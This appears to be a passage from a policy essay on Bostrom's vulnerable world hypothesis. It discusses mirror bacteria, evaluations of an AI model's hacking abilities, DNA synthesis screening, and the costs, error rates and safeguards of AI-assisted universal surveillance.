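Two recent cases help show how close real technologies come to Type-1. One, from biology, is the mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Some of the 38 authors had hoped to create such bacteria, and most were initially sceptical of the danger. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. Many natural predators of bacteria, including viruses,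 would probably be unable to attack them. The authors could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They doubted that antibiotics or other countermeasures could stop the spread, because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems.

Their evidence is indirect, because nobody can test a whole mirror-image organism without making it. It includes experiments on individual mirror-image proteins, which provoke weak immune responses. They call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and ask other scientists to look for mistakes in it.

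James Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies, pointed out that a 1992 letter in *Science* and a 2010 *Wired* article had already raised much the same worry. The recent warning had more effect. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the proceedings of that workshop, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* lists further meetings at the Institut Pasteur and the University of Manchester. The people who issued the warning believe that no researchers are now actively trying to make mirror bacteria, although RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* notes that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (July 2026) described mirror life as still strictly hypothetical, but reported that preventing it was proving harder than one might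 think. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (November 2026) reported that scientists may now be able to detect it. Detection would help people notice an escape, but wouldn't by itself stop one.

Mirror bacteria probably meet the condition of destructiveness, if the analysis is right, because they would reproduce and a single release might be enough. They clearly fail the condition of ease. Smith told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group with a podcast, that people put the cost at roughly $500 million to $1 billion. The *Science* paper judged the capability to be at least a decade away, and two of the same researchers, writing for Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. AI that speeds up laboratory work could make those estimates too long. For now, nobody in the apocalyptic residual could make mirror bacteria.

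The first success would change that. Adamala and colleagues expect that once somebody had made a mirror bacterium with built-in safeguards, others could fairly easily remove the safeguards or repeat the work without them. Curious, well-meaning scientists might therefore create a Type-1 vulnerability by doing the hard part. If the first bacterium had escaped by accident before anyone understood the risk, that would have been a Type-0 case, which the warning has made less likely.

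Mirror life is also the closest real counterpart to Nielsen's magnesium planet. Evolution proceeds by small steps and cannot reverse the handedness of a whole organism, so billions of years of natural history provide no evidence of what mirror life would do. The danger depends on the historical accident that all life shares one handedness. But scientists recognised that mirror life would probably be a black ball at least a decade before they could create it, which is more warning than Bostrom's darker scenarios allow.

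### AI that can hack

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for general release and instead gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software.

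The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

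Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence, estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free use to the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

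These results bear on Hanson's request for data. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time of AI hacking ability at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster estimate. The trend is steep and well documented, but it concerns what the models can do in tests, and Hanson asked about harm. A month after Mythos's release, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) found that people in cybersecurity were calmer than governments.

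Hacking AI most easily meets the motive condition for a Type-1 vulnerability, since plenty of people already attack computers for money, politics or fun. It partly meets the ease condition. In *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026), early users said the models still needed skilled people to direct them and check their work, and Anthropic restricted access at first. That restriction may not matter much in the long run. By late June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users.

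It does not, however, meet the condition of destructiveness, since nothing in these tests comes near 1.2 billion deaths or a halving of world output for more than ten years. Defenders can use the same models, and once they fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected, although Epoch AI expects that wide availability of the models would force defenders to patch much faster than they do now. The worst case is probably the one Manheim's argument suggests, in which an attack on widely shared software spreads through everything that depends on it. That could be extremely costly, but it would meet Bostrom's economic threshold only if people could not repair or replace their computer systems for over a decade.

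## Whether milder measures would be enough

Software patches protect people from hackers without anyone watching them or overruling their government. Bostrom mostly judges such milder measures one at a time, so his argument that none of them gives general protection applies less to what they could do together.

### Halting technology, or changing its order

Bostrom thinks a complete halt to invention is unrealistic, and that the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular lines of research is more plausible. One of his candidates is laser isotope separation, which could let people enrich uranium with less energy and in smaller plants. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for the danger of easier enrichment.

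Governments already restrict some dangerous research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, on a new policy that treats some categories of research as "too risky to pursue". Biologists also turned away from mirror bacteria, though no law required it. But in both cases somebody had to recognise the danger first, and neither a national policy nor a scientific consensus can make everyone else abstain.

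People who cannot stop a technology may still be able to influence when it arrives. The principle of differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection comes first or soon afterwards. Suppose a new weapon brings a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every month until a defence exists. The total risk is about 21 per cent if the defence takes two years and about 11 per cent if it takes one. Bostrom therefore also rejects the excuse that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. Unless a scientist's work is a waste of time, it brings the discovery forward, and bringing it forward by a month may add a month of danger.

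The principle only postpones the disaster if the defence never comes, or if attackers still have the advantage once both sides have developed everything they can. Bostrom notes that many people would still prefer a delay.

Nielsen thinks a more immediate difficulty is that safety is roughly a public good, so markets supply too little of it. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to third parties, perhaps with an "AI danger tax", but thinks the idea still needs thorough analysis. One complication is that the worst harms lie in the future, when it may be too late to charge anyone for them.

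### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related proposal in his essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc, where the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. Buterin wants people to build technologies that make it easier to defend against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation, preferably ones that work without a central authority. Cleaner indoor air, for example, protects people from a pathogen whoever released it. He argues that free societies do better where defence is easy, as it was in the mountains of Switzerland.

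Nielsen finds considerable overlap between Buterin's approach and Bostrom's principle. He thinks Buterin puts more weight on bringing the market into line with that principle, but that neither has worked out how to do this. They also disagree about central power, since Bostrom regards protective technology as a helpful supplement to strong institutions, while Buterin chooses it partly to avoid needing them. Buterin's approach works only where defence can win, and a Type-1 black ball, such as an easily made nuclear bomb, is dangerous because defence cannot win against it, at least for a time.

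Buterin set out to rely on decentralized defence, but he has since moved some way towards global control. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and the signatures would cover either every chip or none, so that no country could exempt its own. This power over hardware is narrow and meant for an emergency, but it is still a form of global governance.

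### Mapping the urn

To slow dangerous technologies, people have to know which ones they are. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as an essentially random process and then asks how to police the results. He argues that it would make more sense to identify the dangerous technologies, the black balls in Bostrom's urn, and leave them undeveloped. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows what a player must invent before each new invention becomes available. Researchers could then mark the dangerous branches in advance.

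A good mechanic can repair one of a car's tens of thousands of parts with only a rough mental picture of what the groups of parts do and which ones tend to fail, though the task looks hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars. Ćirković argues that technology should be easier to map than art or abstract science, because engineers develop it in steps that they can explain, usually from existing technologies. He points to "exploratory engineering", the study of what known physics would allow people to build, and to methods that aerospace planners use to rank technologies under uncertainty. He answers critics who call the space of possible technologies too complex to map by noting that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte, for instance, thought nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. Ćirković admits that this doesn't show the problem can be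 solved, but he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic.

The charge of randomness is a fair criticism of the original metaphor but less fair as a criticism of the whole paper, because Bostrom concedes that the urn needs the textures and strings he adds to it. A map would be a systematic record of those textures. Ćirković presents the map as an addition to Bostrom's policies and acknowledges that it could count as a kind of risk assessment.

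The two therefore disagree mainly about how much such a map could show. Mechanics know where cars fail because many cars have failed, and nobody has that experience with undiscovered technologies. A map can mark a danger that follows from known science, such as mirror life. It is much less likely to mark one that depends on a fact nobody has found yet, just as nobody once knew how many neutrons a splitting nucleus releases. A good map could also do harm, because the apocalyptic residual could use it to find black balls.

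### Changing what people want

Reducing the number of people who would use a black ball would also make the world safer, but how well this works depends on the type of vulnerability. In a Type-2a case, the dangerous actors may be only a few states, and Bostrom points out that the "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do.

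In a Type-2b case, nearly everyone shares the motive for the harmful action. For example, an action might save each person a small share of their annual income but devastate civilization if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world, which would fit how little most people give to global charity. If people became altruistic enough to resist savings below 2 per cent, that would prevent disaster only in cases where the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. He acknowledges that people may give up more to avoid causing harm than to do good, which would make the outlook somewhat better.

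Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities, and a short calculation gives this result. Suppose that *M* people are willing and able to use a weapon, and that devastation takes *R* of them. Bostrom assumes that *R* is spread evenly over *k* orders of magnitude. If *M* is at the top of that range, there are always enough users, and halving *M* prevents devastation only if *R* lies between *M*/2 and *M*. That interval has a length of log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, on a logarithmic scale of length *k*, so halving *M* removes log₁₀(2)/*k* of the risk.

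The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of the risk removed by halving the residual |
|---|---|
| *R* even on a logarithmic scale over six orders of magnitude, with *M* at the top | 5% |
| The same over three orders of magnitude | 10% |
| The same, but with *M* only one order of magnitude above the smallest possible *R* | 30% |
| *R* even on an ordinary scale, from zero up to *M* | 50% |
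| One success is enough, and the expected number of successes is 0.08 | about 50% |
| One success is enough, and the expected number of successes is 10 | under 1% |

Halving the residual can also achieve nothing. Bostrom illustrates his assumption with weapons that let an average person kill a million people, ten million, and so on up to everyone alive. Even with the weakest of these, about 1,200 successful users would kill enough people to reach his threshold. If the residual has 8,200 members and they all succeed, cutting it to 4,100 still leaves more than enough to reach it.

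The low figures are reasonable for a true Type-1 vulnerability, which by definition makes devastation extremely likely. But weapons that are still hard to use also matter, and halving the number of people who try to use them nearly halves the risk. It also roughly doubles the average wait before the first success, which gives defenders more time. Ćirković would shrink the residual by opposing totalitarian regimes and ideologies, which he believes radicalize many of the people in it.

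### Secrecy, materials, deterrence and caution

Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, and its record is poor. American agencies tried and failed to block strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s, and a public argument over whether to publish some bird flu research drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. But Bostrom also notes that successful suppression might never become public, so the known cases probably understate how well secrecy works. Szilard did persuade some colleagues to hold back their work on fission. A stopgap may also be enough if a defence is on its way.

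Controls on materials have worked better. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one. Bostrom calls such controls a great way to reduce some threats, though they would be useless against "easy nukes". A critic can reply that he invented that example to have no bottleneck, whereas real nuclear weapons have one in fissile material. This precedent is encouraging, but it can't show that every future weapon will have a bottleneck.

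Deterrence cannot stop everyone, but several of the motives Bostrom lists, such as extortion and curiosity, belong to people who mostly would not want to be caught. An extortionist, for example, wants to survive and spend the money. Deterrence therefore reduces the number of people willing to use a destructive technology, and its effect can be calculated in the same way as the effect of changing their motives.

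Greater caution by developers does not protect against a weapon that anyone can build. Risk assessment protects people only if somebody acts on it, and it can also spread dangerous ideas. Scientists did act on the warning about mirror bacteria, which is a good counterexample to pessimism about risk assessment.

### Screening DNA orders

Biotechnology is a good test of targeted controls. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, and some make their own on benchtop machines. A company can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and refuse or report suspicious orders. This screening adds a check to a purchase researchers already make, without requiring surveillance of the rest of the population.

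*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the American government issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010. Britain published its own guidance in October 2024, asking suppliers to verify every customer's identity. By then, the United States had made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025, however, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and the new policy did not appear until 5 November 2026.

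Under a new US policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters. Those suppliers must use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes effect in stages and will not apply in full until October 2027.

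The federal policy does not bind anyone who works without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens is done without federal funding. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding from Congress. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. That idea has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in favour of such a law. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American companies that make DNA.

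Other countries are further behind or have chosen weaker rules. No binding global standard exists, so the scrutiny an order for synthetic nucleic acids receives can depend more on the supplier and the country than on the risk, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose screening and reporting duties across the EU (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread anyway, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American buyers. If so, there could be some international protection without a global authority.

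The evidence on whether screening works is encouraging but limited, and even good software protects only the suppliers that use it. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four tools and found that two performed robustly and the other two improved after upgrades. He also called for new approaches, because AI keeps changing what the tools have to recognise. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one possible aid, Google DeepMind's proof of concept for watermarking AI-designed proteins.

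Even supporters of screening do not expect complete coverage. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 under which more than 80 per cent of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Reaching those targets would make an attack considerably harder, but it would fall well short of the near-impossibility that Bostrom wants for a pathogen that could kill billions.

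A second measure is to restrict who can work in laboratories. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess the staff who will work with them, and federal agencies also vet those staff. Bostrom thinks such checks could make a real difference in the first years after a biological black ball emerges, while only specialists could use it. But he notes that countries do not coordinate their checks, and that the checks focus on samples of microbes, though information and technology increasingly matter more.

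All these controls also weaken as the work gets easier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* warns that governments lack the awareness and enforcement capacity to keep up as technical barriers rapidly fall. Some biologists see this as a reason to prepare for outbreaks as well as try to prevent them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening necessary but only one of many tools, according to *Science* reporting summarized by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

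### General protection or enough protection

No measure on this list protects against every black ball, so the second premise holds for each one alone. All of them together, however, might not leave a large risk. If five independent measures each stopped 70 per cent of attempts, only about one attempt in 400 would get past them all. But these measures are not independent. Secrecy, material controls and laboratory checks all work best while a weapon is hard to make, so a discovery like "easy nukes" would defeat all three at once.

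How much targeted controls on biotechnology would reduce the overall risk depends on how much of that risk comes from biotechnology. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a Type-1 catastrophe is 10 per cent a century, that biotechnology accounts for 90 per cent of it, and that targeted controls remove 80 per cent of the biotechnology risk. The remaining risk is 2.8 per cent a century. If biotechnology accounts for only 30 per cent of the original risk, the same controls leave 7.6 per cent.

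Someone who accepts the first set of numbers might reasonably decide that DNA screening is enough, especially if universal surveillance would bring comparable risks of its own. A person looking further ahead might agree on every fact about screening and still find it insufficient, because 2.8 per cent a century adds up to about 25 per cent over a thousand years.

Bostrom's case for going beyond partial measures rests mainly on dangers that nobody has identified yet. A critic who wants to cover only the most likely dangers must believe that the unidentified ones are rare, or that people will notice them in time to design new controls. Mirror life came with at least a decade's warning, but the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, less than seven years after physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, even though it was extremely hard to build.

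## Universal surveillance and preventive policing

If the next black ball comes with less warning than fission did, nobody will have time to design controls for it. Bostrom's general remedy is therefore preventive policing, which means watching people rather than particular technologies. He thinks its feasibility depends on how long a weapon takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from things people should be free to do. In 2019 he already found it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could cope with a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

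### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes an imaginary system called the "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive surveillance might look like. The name recalls Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one unseen guard could look into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify in real time what the wearer is doing, how the wearer's hands are moving and what objects are nearby.

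When the programs detect something suspicious, they pass the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a huge office complex that operates day and night. A "freedom officer" there watches and listens to the feed. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. If the wearer refuses to stop after repeated warnings, the police may arrest them.

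People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. AI programs and human supervisors monitor everything the officers do. Encryption on a plotter's own computer would not help him much, because the tag would record his typing and his screen.

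Bostrom gave the system an Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways people could use it. He offers it as an illustration, and its details could change. For example, glasses could replace the necklace, or only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear a device, though that would help only if the authorities already knew whom to suspect. The AI in this scheme raises alarms and people decide how to respond, whereas in the "AI Nanny" that the researcher Ben Goertzel proposed some years earlier, an AI would do the policing itself.

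### What it would cost

Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person for a year cost about $140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Monitoring today's 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion, which is just under 1 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $120 trillion). When he published the claim in 2019, there were about 7.7 billion people and world GDP was below $90 trillion, so the cost would have been around 1.2 per cent. The claim was true then only at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and gives a much higher figure for world GDP. By that measure, the share today is a little over half of 1 per cent. Market rates are probably the better test for cameras and chips, which countries buy on world markets, while purchasing-power parity suits the wages of local staff.

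The cost would also be a larger share of output in poor countries than the world average. In a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, $140 is 14 per cent of output. Richer countries would have to cover most of the cost there or leave the country unmonitored.

The $140 is an assumption, because Bostrom does not estimate what the system would cost. A more recent calculation by the podcaster Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, gives a rough check on one part of the cost, the AI that interprets the video. It assumes that an AI model looks at one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras. At 1,000 tokens (the units of data that such models process) per frame and ten cents per million tokens, the total is about $30 billion a year. That is about $315 per camera, so interpreting the video from a freedom tag with a single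 camera would alone cost more than twice Bostrom's figure. One frame every ten seconds is also too slow to follow someone's hands, and one frame a second would cost about $3,150 per person.

However, Patel observes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold every year. If that continued, even one frame a second would cost about $32 per person two years later. The remaining money would have to pay for the tags, data transmission, storage, sensors in buildings, and staff.

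Staff might not be the largest cost. If the AI flagged each person once a year and an officer spent ten minutes on each alarm, the world would need about 760,000 full-time officers. At one alarm per person per month, it would need about 9 million, and if each cost $20,000 a year, their pay would be about 16 per cent of the $1.15 trillion. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, those 9 million officers would include about nine such people unless recruiters kept them out.

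Bostrom suggests that at $140 the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. Rich countries typically spend between 1 and 2 per cent of their output on those services, so the system would have to cut that spending by roughly half or more to pay for itself through these savings alone. The benefit to people spared from crime could be larger. But Bostrom expects the system to save money only if it works as advertised, which is much harder to establish than its price.

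### How many attackers it could miss

Suppose that each of the 8,200 people in Bostrom's estimate of the residual makes one attempt, and that the system has an independent chance *m* of missing each attempt. If a single success is fatal, as with a pathogen that could kill billions, the chance that everyone survives is (1 − *m*)^8,200. For this chance to reach 99 per cent, the system can miss only about one attempt in 800,000. With three times as many would-be attackers over the following century, it could miss only about one in 2.4 million.

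Policing can stop a far smaller share of attacks and still prevent devastation when devastation takes many separate attacks. If it took 500 successful attacks in the "easy nukes" scenario, stopping about 94 per cent of attempts would keep the damage below Bostrom's threshold, though attackers might still destroy nearly 500 cities. Stopping 99.9 per cent would reduce that number to about eight. Even quite imperfect policing would therefore be valuable against this kind of weapon.

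Attacks that take longer to prepare are also easier to catch. If a plot takes a year and each day brings an independent 3.7 per cent chance of noticing it, the overall miss rate is one in 800,000. If the work takes four hours and the system gets one chance an hour, each chance has to be about 97 per cent to achieve the same miss rate. Surveillance is thus much better suited to stopping "moderately easy bio-doom", which takes five people a year, than a weapon that someone can build in an afternoon.

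All these figures assume that one miss does not make another more likely, which is probably too optimistic. AI classifiers have systematic blind spots, and attackers can look for them. If somebody published a way of making bomb assembly look like cooking, thousands of people could use it before anyone corrected the software. Watching a plot for a year also adds little if the AI misclassifies the same activity the same way every day.

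Ordinary breakdowns would also create gaps in surveillance. If one tag in a thousand had a flat battery at any given time, 8.2 million people would be unmonitored. The authorities would have to treat each silent tag as a possible attack or accept a gap that any attacker could use. Testing whether the system was good enough would be very hard. To give testers 95 per cent confidence that it missed no more than one attempt in 800,000, the system would have to catch every one of about 2.4 million staged attempts, and the people staging them might not behave like real plotters.

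### How many innocent people it would flag

A system can catch more attackers by flagging people more readily, but it also flags more innocent people. Because would-be attackers are rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces far more innocent suspects than guilty ones. This table shows the results for a population of 8.2 billion. The last column assumes a residual of one person in a hundred million, or 82 people.

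| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Per plotter, if there are 8,200 plotters | Per plotter, if there are 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 million | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001% | 8,200 | 1 | 100 |

Bostrom suggests that after "easy nukes" had ruined a few great cities, a frightened public would probably give strong support to locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, though he does not recommend the policy. With 8,200 plotters, that ratio would mean 820,000 innocent prisoners, a false-positive rate of about 0.01 per cent across the world's population. A rate of 0.1 per cent would be ten times too high for that ratio. He also mentions imprisoning anyone who appears to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Among people just above that threshold,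 there would be 99 innocent people for each plotter, almost the same ratio. He notes that a milder policy could instead keep such suspects away from dangerous equipment and materials.

The rates in the table apply to a whole year, or however long the system operates, but under continuous monitoring people are assessed repeatedly. A false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent *per day* would flag 820,000 people a day, or produce about 300 million false alarms a year. To keep the total at 820,000 a year, the system could make only one false alarm in about 3.7 million person-days.

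Most alarms in the Panopticon would lead only to an officer looking at a video feed, so more mistakes would be acceptable from the AI than from a court. If it flagged 8.2 million innocent people in a year and officers cleared 90 per cent of them, 820,000 would remain, which matches the ratio of a hundred innocent people to one plotter. But officers would also clear some real plotters by mistake. If they cleared one in every hundred of the 8,200 plotters, 82 would get through. The world might survive that if each could destroy one city, but not if each had a pathogen capable of killing billions.

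In a note, Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of this reviewing. The system would send anonymized video to a hundred randomly chosen people and forward the original to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. If each reviewer independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, just under 3 per cent of the innocent people flagged by the AI would reach the authorities. That would cut 8.2 million suspects to about 230,000.

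The number of plotters who would get past this citizens' panel depends heavily on what reviewers can recognize. The panel would miss about one plotter in 2.6 million if 30 per cent of people would recognize an attack when they saw one, but about one in 430 if only 20 per cent would. If the preparations looked exactly like cooking, all hundred reviewers would probably miss them.

### What AI surveillance can do so far

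AI has already removed much of the labour that used to limit surveillance. *The future of surveillance* (Garfinkel, 2018) described Chinese provinces where cameras recognized jaywalkers by their faces and fined them automatically. *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025), from the American Civil Liberties Union, warned about more general systems. It compared them to having police officers and guards on every block, constantly watching for suspicious behaviour and noting details such as people's clothes. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) described systems that answer questions about video footage in ordinary language. An investigator could ask, for example, when a man with a red bag walked past, without watching the recording.

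AI can also combine other kinds of records. David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points was once computationally impractical but is now trivial.

These reports describe what AI can do, but none gives an error rate for recognizing someone who is preparing an attack. Such a rate would be hard to measure. Testers can check face recognition against labelled photographs, but there are very few recordings of people preparing to commit mass murder, and none involving weapons that have not been invented yet. Garfinkel makes the fair point that the accuracy of software is easier to measure than that of an individual police officer, whose judgements of "reasonable suspicion" almost nobody counts. For now, the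 evidence supports Bostrom's expectation that mass surveillance will become cheap much more strongly than the idea that such surveillance could be almost perfectly reliable.

### Building the system but leaving it on standby

Bostrom suggests that a state could develop the means for intrusive surveillance in advance but use them far below their full extent, since a black ball might leave no time to build a Panopticon after it appeared. Keeping them on standby would spare people constant monitoring in normal times. Having the capacity for preventive policing would also move the world out of one part of the semi-anarchic default condition.

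A surveillance system kept off until a threat emerged would not catch anyone who finished preparing before the authorities switched it on. If the first sign of a new pathogen were an outbreak, for instance, surveillance would begin too late to prevent the release. The system's error rate would also be poorly known because it would rarely be used, and its first real test might come during a panic.

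The greater danger is that someone switches the surveillance system on for another purpose. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory home cameras that officials activated only with a warrant. Sanchez warned that even if officials respected the law for many years, the cameras would be hard to remove and would give too much power to any later government that wanted to abuse them.

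Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might still reduce the risk of totalitarianism if the alternative were a worse project begun in a crisis. He also thinks that societies may drift towards near-total surveillance anyway, because consumer products, targeted advertising, public anger about crimes such as child abuse, and authoritarian rulers encourage it. This is a reasonable argument for designing safeguards early but a weaker one for building the system, because people who panic in a crisis could also use a finished system.

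Recent American experience suggests that legal limits on surveillance are weak protection. Schneier writes in *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* that the US government used to mostly follow the many laws on how agencies could share and combine their databases, but no longer seems to under the second Trump administration. Patel argues that mass surveillance is already largely legal in the United States, because the Fourth Amendment does not protect data that people give to banks, phone companies and internet providers. This is slightly overstated, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for records of a phone's location over a long period. But if Patel is right that a shortage of staff was the main practical limit on mass surveillance, AI removes that limit and leaves only a political norm against it.

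Companies that supply AI can refuse to help, but this protects people only while every capable supplier refuses. According to The Hill, Anthropic lost its government contract because of a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance of Americans. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post from inside the company, reports an explicit understanding that OpenAI's models will not carry out domestic mass surveillance, including by analysing commercially available data. The post also argues that people had focused too much on the contract's wording and that carrying out the rules matters more. It adds that the public might never have heard of overreach by the National Security Agency without Edward Snowden's leaks. A standby system would probably need a more reliable check than leaks.

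### Structured transparency

Bostrom's main technical safeguard is "structured transparency", in which each decision-maker sees only the information they legitimately need. Software would redact or anonymize the rest, and several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is highly effective at its official task yet somewhat resistant to other uses, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

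Garfinkel explains the idea with a bag that may contain a bomb. A police officer could find out by opening the bag, but would also see everything else in it. A perfectly accurate sniffer dog would reveal only whether there was a bomb. The owner can also see that the police used a dog and hear whether it barked, so the search is easy to check.

Cryptography can do something similar with data. Suppose police believe one person robbed three banks, and want to know whose phone was near all three. Traditionally they would collect tens of thousands of records from nearby phone masts and search for a name that appeared at all three locations. Garfinkel describes a method from 2014 that compares encrypted lists and reveals only the names they share, perhaps only one or two. It uses secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their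 data. A related method finds tax fraud by comparing what one company reports buying with what another reports selling, and Garfinkel believed the Estonian government had used it.

Other tools would help outsiders check the authorities. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In 2016, Joshua Kroll showed that an agency could often use such proofs to convince the public that it was still following an approved procedure, without publishing details that would help people evade it. Automation would also leave better records than human analysts do and remove some temptations to misuse the data. NSA staff had looked up their partners and former partners often enough that the practice had a name, "LoveInt".

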